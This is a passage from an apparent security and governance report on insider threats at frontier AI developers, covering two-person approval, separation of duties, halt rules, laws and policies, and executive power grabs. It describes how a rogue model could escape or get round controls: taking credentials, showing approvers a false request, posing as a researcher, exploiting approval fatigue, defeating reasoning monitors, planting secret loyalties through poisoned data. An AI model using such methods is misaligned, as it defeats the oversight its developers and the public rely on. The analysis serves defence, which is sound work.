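|---|---|---|
| No approval needed | 100% | 1 in 100 |
| One fixed approver | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Requester picks one of 20 approvers | 18% | 1 in 550 |
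| Requester picks two of 20 approvers | 1.7% | 1 in 5,900 |
| Approver reports to the requester and complies half the time | 50% | 1 in 200 |

Letting the requester choose the approver makes collusion 18 times as likely as having a fixed approver. This is a worst case, because it assumes the requester knows which colleague is corrupt, and a requester who asks around to find out might be reported. Software that assigns the approver at random brings the chance back to 1 per cent for each request. But a requester who can withdraw a request and try again will eventually reach the corrupt colleague, so the company should record and review withdrawn and refused requests.

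A security team may care more about whether the company has any colluding pair. If 21 people can all both request and approve, the chance that at least two are corrupt is about 1 in 54. Cutting the group to six lowers the chance to about 1 in 700.

NIST suggests rotating approval duties to reduce collusion. Rotation keeps two colleagues from working together long enough to become loyal to each other, and it limits how long a corrupt pair has to act. It doesn't change the chance that any particular pair is corrupt, and over time it makes two corrupt people more likely to work together, because 20 people can form 190 different pairs under rotation but only 10 if the pairs are fixed. Rotation therefore helps more against colleagues who become friends and then conspire than against two spies planted by the same agency.

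Spies also break the assumption that approvers act independently, since an intelligence service that needs two signatures will try to plant or recruit two people. RAND describes recruiters who pretend to be someone else and invent a goal that suits the employee's beliefs. They may ask for a small favour, then threaten to expose the employee for doing it. A second approver still at least doubles the number of people the service has to recruit, and each attempt could reveal the operation.

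Reporting lines weaken this control more than any of the problems above. If the approver works for the requester and complies half the time, the second signature only halves the risk. An executive who can ask four subordinates in turn, each with an even chance of complying, will get a signature 94 per cent of the time. An executive who can dismiss an approver and appoint another is almost certain to get one. Adding more subordinates to the pool increases the risk. Requiring the signature of one approver whom the executive can't dismiss restores most of the protection, though that person may have to come from outside the company.

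Anthropic's system of May 2025 required a colleague to authorise access requests, but Anthropic did not claim that this protected the weights against "sophisticated insiders". Its security standard excluded this group, which consisted of people who held or could request access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic claimed a more modest benefit, that a takeover of any single account was less likely to expose the weights. Its later policy recommends that the industry protect itself against insiders up to and including the chief executive, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

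### When a model makes the request

A rogue model that has obtained one employee's credentials can request a copy of its weights, but it can't approve the request under the same name. It needs a second person's credentials, as the thieves in Bangladesh did. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents reached an internal system that stored secrets, and a store like that may hold both people's credentials. A physical security key is much harder for a model to use, because somebody has to touch it. Both the requester and the approver should have one, and the approver's screen has to show the action that will run. Otherwise a model that controls the approver's computer could display a harmless request and submit a different one.

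The model might instead persuade an approver. Posing as a researcher, it could write that the team has to copy a model to another cluster tonight for a recovery test. The approver is honest and the credentials are genuine, so neither vetting nor cryptography helps.

Adding approvers may help little if they all rely on the same evidence. Suppose each approver spots 70 per cent of false requests. If their judgements are independent, two approvers miss only 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent. But if both only read the same well-written explanation, they may fail on the same requests and together miss nearly 30 per cent. They do better when each checks something different. If a researcher asks to copy model weights to a second cluster, for example, one approver can telephone the researcher while the other confirms with the cluster's owners that they are expecting a copy.

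A mandatory delay also helps. RAND's SL3 benchmark requires security staff to review sensitive actions before anyone can carry them out. OpenAI's agent hesitated but gave in to a message with a six-minute deadline, and people under time pressure make similar mistakes. If every copy takes a day to approve, a request for same-day approval is suspicious.

The company should also treat an agent and the employee it works for as a single party. An employee who signs a request written by their own agent has probably relied on the agent's explanation of why the request is necessary. Whether a separate AI system could ever count as an approver depends on how far the company can trust it.

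### Which actions need several approvals

A developer can't require several signatures for everything. The table sets out the actions that most need approval and the reason under each threat.

| Action | Escape | Power grab |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the full weights | The copy may end up beyond the developer's control | A faction could run the copy in private |
| Making or running a helpful-only version | A capable agent loses trained restraints | A faction gets help with harmful plans |
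| Changing training code or data | A model could shape its successor | An insider could plant a secret loyalty |
| Switching off logs or monitors | A model could work unseen | Nobody could later prove what the leaders asked for |
| Changing the approval rules or the pool of approvers | A model could approve its own requests | An executive could appoint loyal approvers |
| Connecting a test to the internet, or raising an outbound limit | Opens a route out | Not on this list |
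| Letting an agent raise its own permissions | Turns a small foothold into a large one | Not on this list |
| Very large private runs | Not on this list | Gives a few people an enormous workforce |
| Changing a public model's system prompt | Not on this list | Lets one person change what millions of users read |

The top five actions are on both lists, so one set of controls can cover them. RAND asks for approval from several people before anyone copies the weights or changes sensitive code, and Forethought suggests the same for access to models without guardrails. Logging needs this control too. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report includes a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

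A developer that planned for only one threat would overlook some of the remaining four actions. A faction inside the company doesn't need an internet connection or a higher outbound limit, because its members can read the model's answers at their desks. An agent that can raise its own permissions is a danger mainly when the agent is untrustworthy. A faction would, however, want a very large private run. A rogue model may also want many copies of itself, but it can start on a single server, so a threshold for large runs would catch it late.

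A run's size alone is a poor test of whether it is suspicious. OpenAI put 10,000 agents to work on a mathematics problem, and an approver would presumably have agreed to that. A large run is more suspicious if only a few people can see what it is for. The company also has to count runs by the same group together, or somebody could avoid an approval threshold of 1,000 agents by launching 20 runs of 500.

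An approval rule works only if the action is impossible without approval. When a set-up error left Claude models connected to the internet during cybersecurity tests, nobody had decided to open the connection, so nobody would ever have asked two approvers to review it. The network has to block such connections by default, so that opening one requires a request.

### Separation of duties and secret loyalties

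Requiring two people to approve a single action doesn't protect a model whose training takes thousands of actions over many months. To guard against secret loyalties, Forethought recommends separation of duties, in which different teams control different stages of development. One team might prepare the data, another write the training code, a third test the model and a fourth deploy it.

A person who controls all four stages can add training examples that favour a particular politician, adjust the code to give those examples more weight, leave the relevant questions out of the tests and release the result. With separate teams, the same person controls only one stage, but that may be enough. Someone on the data team who adds the examples doesn't need an accomplice if the other teams use what they receive without checking it. Separation of duties therefore depends on each team inspecting the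 previous team's work.

Forethought recommends that several people review all code used in a model's development. A reviewer might ask why a program gives extra weight to examples that mention one name. Anthropic's May 2025 measures are narrower and cover the repositories that hold model weights and security infrastructure. They require additional reviews for some changes and assign the most critical parts to designated teams. Every change also carries a cryptographic signature, so an investigator can later identify whose key signed it.

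Reviewing data is harder because there is so much of it. A person who spends 30 seconds on each of a million examples needs more than 8,000 hours, or about four working years. If 500 of the million are poisoned and a reviewer reads 1,000 at random, the chance of seeing at least one is about 39 per cent. The reviewer may still not recognise it, because a poisoned example may look ordinary on its own.

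For a time, Anthropic checked a representative sample of its later-stage training data and rewards against the published principles for Claude's behaviour. It stopped doing this routinely because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had not already caught, and a recent repeat also found nothing. The data may have been clean, but a representative sample would probably miss a small amount of deliberate poisoning. A better check for poisoning would look for patterns across the whole dataset, such as the same name turning up in unrelated examples.

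Automation could undo the separation without anyone intending it. If AI agents do the work of all four teams and one executive directs the agents, that executive controls all four stages, even though they remain formally separate. Forethought therefore wants different human teams to control the stages even after AI can do all the work. Those people would have to understand the work well enough to notice problems, which will become harder as the agents improve.

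Forethought also recommends testing the whole arrangement. Under conditions as realistic as possible, a designated team would try to plant a secret loyalty in a model and to gain unauthorised access to a model without guardrails. If the team gets a loyalty through review, the company learns which stage failed. The test also needs safeguards, because the team would be practising the attacks that the controls are meant to prevent.

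### Approval fatigue

Agents are so fast and numerous that approvers can't read every request properly. If 500 agents each make 10 sensitive requests in an eight-hour day, a single approver has less than six seconds for each request. Ten approvers splitting the requests would have about a minute for each, which is enough to read a request but hardly enough to verify it.

Nearly all of these requests will be harmless, so approvers learn from experience that refusing is a mistake. This habit raises the risk more than corruption among approvers does. Suppose a tired but honest approver passes 30 per cent of harmful requests. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the requester is corrupt, the overall risk is 3 in 1,000, or 30 times the 1 in 10,000 calculated for collusion by a fixed pair. A model could exploit this by waiting for a busy day, or by creating one by making many harmless requests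 first.

The company can measure how often approvers let bad requests through by planting false ones and counting how many are approved. RAND's measures for SL4 include occasional tests of employees' integrity, and planted requests would also test their attention. Planted requests also give approvers a reason to expect a bad request now and then.

Reducing the number of approval requests helps most. Blockchain News describes a feature of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that asks the user to review a whole plan at the start instead of approving each step. A company could use the same idea for its internal approvals. For example, two people could approve a group of agents to run 200 experiments on certain data with a certain number of chips, and the agents would need no further permission within those limits. But agents often run into obstacles that the plan didn't anticipate, so software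 has to enforce the limits and require new approval for anything outside them. Otherwise, approving the plan would amount to approving whatever the agents do next.

A decision that affects a very large number of conversations deserves more attention than any single conversation, as in the case reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Nobody could approve that many chats one at a time, but two people could spend an hour deciding whether to switch off the filters, for whom and until when.

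People who approve requests one at a time can also miss patterns across them. Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027 and to use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by people and models. Such records could show that two employees always approve each other's requests, or that somebody has obtained a series of small permissions that nobody would have granted all at once.

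### Stopping and restarting

Requiring two people to approve a shutdown could be dangerous. NIST warns organisations to consider this risk where public safety depends on an immediate response. Suppose five people are on call and each has a 60 per cent chance of responding within five minutes. The chance that at least one responds in that time is 99 per cent, but it falls to 91 per cent for at least two and 68 per cent for at least three. Searching for a second approver would have prolonged OpenAI's September incident, in which a run continued for two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

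Stopping a training run without good reason also does much less harm than failing to stop a model that is copying itself to outside machines. In the first case, the company loses computing time and can resume from the last saved version. In the second, it may never get the model back. It therefore makes sense to let one person halt a system but require several to restart it. The person who wants to restart may be under pressure to meet a deadline, and the others can ask whether anyone has found and fixed the fault.

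But a small group could also abuse the power to halt. Leaders who stopped every model except their own would gain exclusive access without copying a file, and they could call the halt an emergency measure. They could halt an audit just before it reached their records. If a government relied on the company's models for its cyber defence, a halt at the right moment might help a coup more than any plan the models could write. A rogue model with one employee's halt permission could stop the monitors watching it. It could also cause so many false alarms that staff took the permission away from everyone.

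A developer can reduce these dangers by limiting what one person can stop. A single employee might be able to halt any research run, but halting a monitor, an audit or a service that governments and hospitals depend on would require two people. The developer would need enough staff on call to find two quickly. A company-wide emergency stop should include the leadership's own runs, so that nobody can use it to stop only other people's work. People outside the reporting line of whoever ordered the halt should hear about it immediately. These limits must also cover indirect ways of halting work. For example, anyone who can disable OpenAI's Control Room can halt every frontier research job, because those jobs get no output without it.

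The restart rule also lets people block a restart by refusing to sign. If a restart needs k approvals from a pool of n people, any n − k + 1 of them can block it. If four of five approvers must agree, any two can keep the company's models switched off indefinitely. If only two must agree, any two can restart a dangerous system. If three must agree, it takes three people either to force a restart or to prevent one.

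## What laws, standards and company policies cover

A developer has to take the precautions described so far, such as requiring two signatures to copy its weights, only if a law or its own published policy requires them. The table compares the main laws, standards and policies by which of the four kinds of insider they might defend against. A kind of insider counts as named if the document mentions it as a threat and requires or recommends some defence, however weak.

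| Instrument | Misaligned model | Ordinary employee | State-backed insider | Senior executive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Named, with sandboxes | Named, with background checks | Left to the company's security goal | Not named |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Named, for internal use | Covered as an internal party | Not named | Not named |
| Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard (May 2025) | Not on the list of attackers | Only those with no access to systems that process weights | Excluded | Excluded if able to get access |
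| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Named, with regular risk reports | Monitoring planned, full protection only recommended | Protection recommended | CEO named, but only in a recommendation |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Named | Covered as an internal actor | Not named | Not named |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Named, with monitoring of reasoning | Covered where it recommends SL3 | Partly covered where it recommends SL4 | Not named |
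| SL5 draft, version 0.1 (March 2026) | Named, without specific measures | Covered | Main target, with outside spies | Same rules as staff, but the company accredits itself |
| NIST's draft on AI data centres (July 2026) | Agents named as insiders | Named, but vetting is out of scope | Not named as an insider | Not named |

### What the law requires

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, AI companies' own safety frameworks became a foundation for the EU AI Act and the AI laws in California and New York. This helps explain why the laws mostly require a company to have a plan but let the company decide much of what goes in it.

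The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess systemic risks and to secure the models and the machines they run on. The voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 offers one way to comply. Signatories must define a security goal that states which attackers their defences should stop, including at least insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state. Each company decides which other attackers to expect, and therefore whether to plan for an employee recruited by a foreign intelligence service.

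Appendix 4.4 of the Code covers insider threats, including "(self-)exfiltration or sabotage carried out by models". It lists background checks on anyone who could reach unreleased weights, staff training on spotting insider threats, sandboxes around models, and checks of training data for signs of tampering. The main defences are the sandboxes against a model that tries to escape and the data checks against a secret loyalty. Other parts of the same appendix include a register of every device that stores the weights and limits on how many people have direct access. A company may replace any of these measures with another that achieves the same goal. If a model does copy itself out, the company has five days to report it to the EU's AI Office.

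California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by "internal or external parties". The framework must also explain how they manage catastrophic risk from their own internal use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The companies send the state regular summaries of their assessments of that internal use.

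California's SB 53 doesn't set a security level, require a second person to approve anything or limit who may use an unreleased model. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, so a company can reduce its risk of a fine by promising less. New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, and amendments have brought it close to SB 53. It gives companies 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, whereas California normally allows 15 days.

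California's definition of catastrophic risk covers escape much better than a power grab. It applies to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also have given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. The definition therefore covers a model that copies itself out and then causes harm on that scale. It probably doesn't cover a chief executive who uses an obedient model to plan a government takeover, because the model is under close human control and the takeover might not injure anyone.

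The EU Code has a similar gap. Every signatory must assess the risks of weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, which could include a power grab, but each company would then be investigating a risk in which its own leaders would be the suspects.

### Misaligned models

Company policies cover misaligned models more fully than they cover any human insider. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months. The report covers its public models and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. If Anthropic finds between reports that it has such a model, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. A rule that applied only at public release would miss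 models the company keeps internal.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its case on eight claims, including that the models probably lack strong covert abilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that Anthropic would probably limit the harm from milder kinds. Another claim is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. Such misalignment would include a secret loyalty, so the report considers at least one danger that starts with a person.

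Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" because of the recent cybersecurity incidents. The company also disclosed Model 2, an internal system that appears to be more powerful than Mythos and that it doesn't plan to release. The policy's rule on internal models already applies to this system.

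*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is METR's external review of the misalignment chapter. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. They had no independent view of the company's systems, so they could test the report's reasoning better than its facts. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and METR kept all its conclusions. The reviewers expect different terms in future.

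Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only if the report is significantly redacted and covers a model that can automate AI research to a defined degree. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's board, can also ask for one.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards that are effective against insiders and a misaligned model. The company chooses the safeguards and may argue that a model is safe because it lacks the necessary abilities, its values are sound or people can oversee it reliably. OpenAI's newer stage-by-stage safety reviews make these provisions more specific for models but add much less about the staff who use them.

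Once a model plans well enough to undermine human control, Google DeepMind's framework relies at first on automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning. The company acknowledges that a more capable model may defeat this monitoring and that it would then need other methods. The framework also calls for a safety case before large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

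The two technical standards recognise the misaligned model as a threat but include few measures specific to it. Thiergart and colleagues rely on the SL5 draft's defences against states to protect against it too. Guo and Tomlinson (2026) write in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft for NIST, that AI agents' autonomy makes them "insiders" as well. They recommend that a data centre trust no user, device, program or workflow by default and check each one continuously. An agent would then have to prove its permissions at every step, even after getting inside the network.

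Guo and Tomlinson also want the data centre to have a technical mechanism that requires a person's final approval for critical actions. Their example is staff accidentally deploying the wrong model or an unapproved one. They don't specify how many people must approve an action or whether the person requesting it may also approve it. The draft covers only the computing environment and leaves personnel, buildings and suppliers to a separate project. Companies don't have to follow the draft. NIST took comments on it until 25 September 2026.

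### Employees and spies

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) has the clearest exclusion in any of these instruments, which concerns sophisticated insiders. The policy sets out AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the protections Anthropic applies to models that could help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. The attackers that ASL-3 security has to stop include criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate espionage teams and internal employees, but a footnote excludes insiders who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic promised robust controls only against basic insiders, who have no such access.

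"Sophisticated" here describes a person's permissions, not their skill. A researcher of modest ability who can request access is a sophisticated insider, and an expert hacker in the sales department is a basic one. The standard therefore covered the employees least able to take the weights. The same footnote excluded every insider compromised by a state, whereas the previous version had excluded only the highly sophisticated ones among them. Anthropic made the change eight days before it first put ASL-3 into effect.

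Anthropic's reasoning is that a model that helps amateurs make weapons is most dangerous when large numbers of people can use it without safeguards, and a widely shared trick for bypassing the safeguards is more likely to cause that than theft is. In its view, the few employees who could steal the weights add little to this risk. For models that automate research, the company was worried about sabotage by the models themselves, which doesn't require theft.

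This argument is reasonable for terrorism, where the danger grows with the number of users, but it fails for a power grab, which a few well-placed employees could carry out. Anthropic was choosing protections for the threats it had listed, which did not include a power grab by its own staff.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. The recommendations reverse the 2025 exclusion. Anthropic now recommends that even malicious employees with the highest access should get no significant help in causing a catastrophe, including through less restricted internal tools or unauthorised changes to a model. It also recommends security roughly at RAND's SL4 against thieves backed by a leading state.

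The recommendation on malicious employees applies only if Anthropic finds that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or that AI has probably helped to double the pace of progress. Without such a finding, neither the company's plans nor its recommendations contain an equivalent rule for employees. The closest substitute is Anthropic's planned search of development records. An older, non-binding list of controls, which Anthropic (2026) keeps on its website, also includes planting fake model weights as a trap. The trap should work equally well on a curious employee and on a model looking for its own files.

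According to The Next Web, a few contractors at data-labelling companies, who had less access than any researcher, exploited a flaw in spring 2026 to obtain an API key (a code that lets a program send requests to a model). They used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks they could reach Mythos Preview without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The route stayed open for several weeks, until an outsider tipped off Anthropic in April. The company then contained the problem within 90 minutes. Nobody took any weights, so Anthropic's security would count as a success under a standard that measures only theft, even though unauthorised people had been using one of the company's most capable models. By August, Anthropic's monitoring still didn't cover all employees or all use of its sensitive clusters.

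Only the SL5 draft treats an insider working for a state as a central problem. Google DeepMind's framework uses RAND's security levels and recommends SL2 for models that help with weapons, SL3 for those that accelerate AI research and SL4 for those that could automate it. It doesn't recommend SL5, the level meant to protect against an employee recruited by a leading state for a top-priority operation, for any model.

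### The dispute over cloud providers

In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its own standard, which promises to protect the weights against corporate espionage teams. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Habryka (2025) applied that promise to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which own many of the data centres where Claude runs. If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered its staff to take the weights, they would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines. A competent team could probably succeed, because most data centres had not yet adopted the hardware protections that would stop it.

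Habryka didn't consider this reckless, and thought the promise had been unrealistically strict from the start. According to the post, there was about a 6 per cent chance that any of the three companies would think an attempt worth the risk within a year.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of security, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections everywhere it deployed its models, with no exceptions for cloud providers, but declined to discuss particular partners. Holden Karnofsky, also at Anthropic, replied that the May 2025 change had put the threat out of scope. On this reading, people at a cloud company can be insiders, and an executive who can reach the machines is a sophisticated insider. Clinton later pointed to the same change. The two replies are compatible, since a company can install the same controls in every data centre without promising that they will stop the data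 centre's owner. Karnofsky also doubted that a cloud company's leaders would approve such a theft at current levels of AI ability.

Habryka objected that "insider" naturally means Anthropic's own employees and contractors. Habryka estimated that the broad reading would exclude about 2,000 to 3,000 people from the security promise, when readers would expect 50 to 100. Karnofsky replied that Anthropic would have more insiders than its partners, because few people at the partners had authorised access to the weights. Anthropic's side also maintained that the promise still covered threats from partner employees who had physical access to the machines but no authorised access to the weights, and that the company was well protected against them.

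Habryka has the better argument about the wording, because the footnote that defines insiders is attached to the words "internal employees" and the standard lists corporate espionage teams separately. But this doesn't show that anyone could have taken the weights, since outsiders have no description of how Anthropic and its partners protect the machines. The standard required Anthropic to document how it would meet the criteria on a partner's premises, and that document would be better evidence on this question than the footnote.

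Karnofsky promised to argue for clearer language in the next version. Version 3.4 no longer lists the attackers it covers and doesn't specify whether a cloud provider's staff are insiders. Guo and Tomlinson describe the underlying problem as a three-way trust dilemma among a model's owner, the data centre's operator and the customers. They recommend confidential computing, which would keep the operator from reading the weights and make the definition of an insider matter less.

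### Senior executives

Senior executives are the least covered of the four actors. Only one instrument in the table names them as a possible threat, and none makes them a main concern. State-backed insiders are the next least covered. Anthropic excluded them outright in 2025 and most other instruments don't mention them, but the SL5 draft makes them a main concern.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the February rewrite of the policy, recommends that developers have an internal usage policy, with controls or monitoring strong enough to keep staff from circumventing it, "up to and including the company’s CEO". The clause also mentions the most privileged technical employees, who could often do more damage alone than the chief executive could. It is still in version 3.4, but it is part of the recommendations for industry, so Anthropic has not promised to apply it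 to its own chief executive.

The recommendation could become closer to a promise in two situations. If Anthropic has a model above the research threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, the company commits to requiring a strong safety argument along the lines of its recommendations, and to delaying development if necessary. It makes a similar commitment if all its competitors with such models can already make that argument. The first condition is well chosen, because exclusive access would be most valuable to a faction when the developer has a large lead, but Anthropic decides for itself whether it has one.

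The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, also give final approval to each risk report and the resulting decisions. The board and the Trust normally see the report afterwards. They must approve it in advance only if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other companies' models. At least 200 employees must receive the full text, which makes it harder for two people to hide a false statement in it. Until July 2026, the policy promised the full text to all staff with regular clearance.

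OpenAI's framework also leaves the final decision to the chief executive or their appointee, though a board committee can reverse it. The SL5 draft's two-person rules would also apply to executives. But the draft lets the company's own chief information security officer accredit its facilities, whereas a government official accredits the secure rooms on which the design is based.

Generally worded rules could still apply to executives. The EU Code's background checks apply to "employees", and the "internal parties" in SB 53 include everyone at the company. SB 53 may be the most useful of these instruments, because it turns a published promise into a legal duty. If a company's framework stated that nobody, including the chief executive, could copy the weights or run a helpful-only model without independent approval, California could fine the company when an executive broke that rule. The company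 could remove the rule later, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic is the only company here with such a rule in writing, but the rule is in a voluntary policy, and Anthropic meets its SB 53 obligations through separate documents. California can enforce the rule only if it also appears in those documents.

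## When the people in charge are the threat

A rule that binds the chief executive works only if someone can enforce it over the chief executive's objections. Technical controls have the same weakness, because each depends on a person or group who can change its settings. Security designers usually assume these people can be trusted.

### Who can change the lock

The two threats differ here, for the following reasons:

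1. Every lock has someone who can change its rules.
2. When a rogue model attacks, that person normally wants the lock to hold.
3. In a power grab, that person may be the attacker.

The same lock can therefore hold a model in and still fail to restrain the people who run the company.

A security control restrains a leader only if changing it requires the consent of someone the leader can't command. Most controls sit under a chain of command. An administrator can switch off the rule that two people must approve a copy of the weights, the head of security can order the administrator to do so, and the chief executive can give orders to the head of security. A few controls seem impossible to change. No one can rewrite the identity key inside a finished chip, and no single employee can rebuild a key that the company has split among several holders. But a chief executive can get around these controls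 by buying different chips or telling staff to store the next model without the split key.

Leaders mostly want to contain a rogue model, since its escape could ruin the company, but they may not see the danger. A model that writes much of a company's security analysis could persuade an honest executive that a limit on outbound data is needlessly strict. Competition can also lead executives to loosen controls, without any deception. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it would lose to its rivals if it did not achieve recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. An executive who believes this will be tempted by any change that saves researchers a week. Forethought expects armed forces to face the same pressure, and they may deploy poorly tested AI systems if they think a war is close.

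A leader could also plot a coup with a model that has hidden goals. Forethought considers it possible that such a coup would succeed at first, but that the model would later take power from the leader. A leader who switches off monitoring to hide a plot also loses its protection against the model. In both cases the leader makes it easier for a rogue model to escape, so a veto that binds leaders would also help against escape.

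The claim that the person in charge may be the attacker is the least certain of the three. Forethought names leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the likeliest to stage an AI-enabled coup, partly because they have the necessary permissions or can demand them. But three engineers could also plot without the chief executive's knowledge. The chief executive would then want the access controls to work, and ordinary ones would work against the engineers much as they do against a thief. Other leaders might seize power only if they happened to get an easy chance. Nobody can identify these leaders in advance, and they may not know themselves that they would do it. They might willingly give up a key today but refuse to do so later.

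### Whether leaders can simply remove the safeguards

A determined leader could dismiss the head of security, replace the approvers and end the audits before beginning to plot. Forethought concedes that leaders could remove many of its proposed safeguards this way, but gives several reasons to adopt them anyway.

There are some safeguards that leaders can't remove alone. A government that buys an AI system can't rewrite the supplier's terms of service by itself. A company that stops sending information to a regulator, or takes away a board's veto, will meet resistance from people with power of their own. This is the best reply because it doesn't depend on the leader's character, but it applies to few of the controls that AI companies use now, since management can change most of them.

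Removing a safeguard can also have downsides and be hard to hide. Forethought expects this to be truer of safeguards that are well established, widely understood and take little of researchers' time. An executive who abolishes an approval rule that delays work by a day can claim to be saving time, but that excuse isn't credible if approval takes 30 seconds. Developers therefore have a reason to make their controls fast as well as strong.

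Visibility helps only if the people who see the change can do something about it. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. Altman returned four days later after a revolt by employees and pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026). An independent review found that the board acted because of a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety. The board had the legal power to remove Altman and used it publicly, but could not make the decision last. Employees, who are supposed to be one of the checks on a leader, took his side.

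Forethought also argues that many would-be plotters are opportunists. Suppose that, of 100 people who might run a frontier developer, one is set on seizing power and nine would try only if it were easy. Safeguards that take a month of determined effort to remove might stop all nine. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real proportions. If they are similar, imperfect safeguards would prevent most attempts, but not the one by the person set on seizing power.

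Finally, leaders who don't know which of them will end up ahead have a reason to accept limits on all of them. This reason weakens once one company has a clear lead, so binding agreements are easier to reach before then.

### Keys and vetoes held by others

The most direct remedy is to give part of a key to people whom the leaders can't dismiss. Splitting the key among five holders, any three of whom can use it, doesn't achieve this if three of them are employees. The company can instead make the key K from two random numbers:

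K = A + B

An AI developer can randomly split the key that decrypts its model weights, K, into two numbers, A and B, that add up to K. It divides A among its own custodians and B among outsiders, such as independent directors or a regulator. Real systems do the addition in wrap-around (modular) arithmetic, so neither A nor B alone reveals anything about K. Both groups have to take part before anyone can decrypt the weights.

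Under this arrangement, a spy who steals everything the outsiders hold gains very little, because they hold only B, and a rogue model has to deceive an extra group of people. The new risk is that the company can't load its own model if the outsiders lose B or refuse to use it. Developers also load weights onto machines too often for a board to approve each occasion. It makes more sense to require the outside key for rare actions, such as copying the full weights to a new site or starting to train a helpful-only version.

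Even then, the outside key doesn't restrain anyone who uses a model that is already running. Management could also have kept a second copy of the weights under an ordinary key from the start, so the outsiders need a way to find out what copies exist.

A veto can cover decisions that don't involve a key. Forethought sees particular promise in contracts between AI companies and governments that let either side block especially dangerous projects. A different kind of veto already exists at OpenAI, where a memorandum with California's attorney general lets the Safety and Security Committee of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

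The power to veto a release is a strong safeguard against an unsafe product. But halting a release could increase the risk of a power grab, because only insiders could then use the model. The people with the veto would also need the power to halt internal use. OpenAI's stage-by-stage safety reviews do cover the move into internal use.

How well the veto works also depends on who holds it. The Foundation appoints and removes every director of OpenAI's commercial company, but many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that under those conditions "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined that board in September 2026, attends the commercial board's meetings as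 a non-voting observer.

### Who can overrule Anthropic's founders

Anthropic became a public company on 19 November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its share offering, describes five classes of stock with very different voting rights.

| Class | Main holders | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, with the founders also holding some | Up to 49.9 per cent on general matters |
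| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders, with one share | 50.1 per cent on general matters, including the election of three directors |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, with one share | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only |
| N | Mostly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None unless the law requires one |

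Public investors can't force Anthropic to weaken its safeguards for profit, but they also can't restrain its leaders. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the company's warning that holders of Class A stock generally can't affect the outcome of any vote. The founders' share follows the split among public investors if most founders can't agree how to vote, so the chief executive, Dario Amodei, can't cast it alone. The share lapses once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

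The trust is the main check on the founders as a group. It has five seats, one of them empty, and Anthropic intends its trustees to have no financial interest in the company. The four directors chosen by the trust would outnumber the other three, and a board majority can ordinarily dismiss a chief executive.

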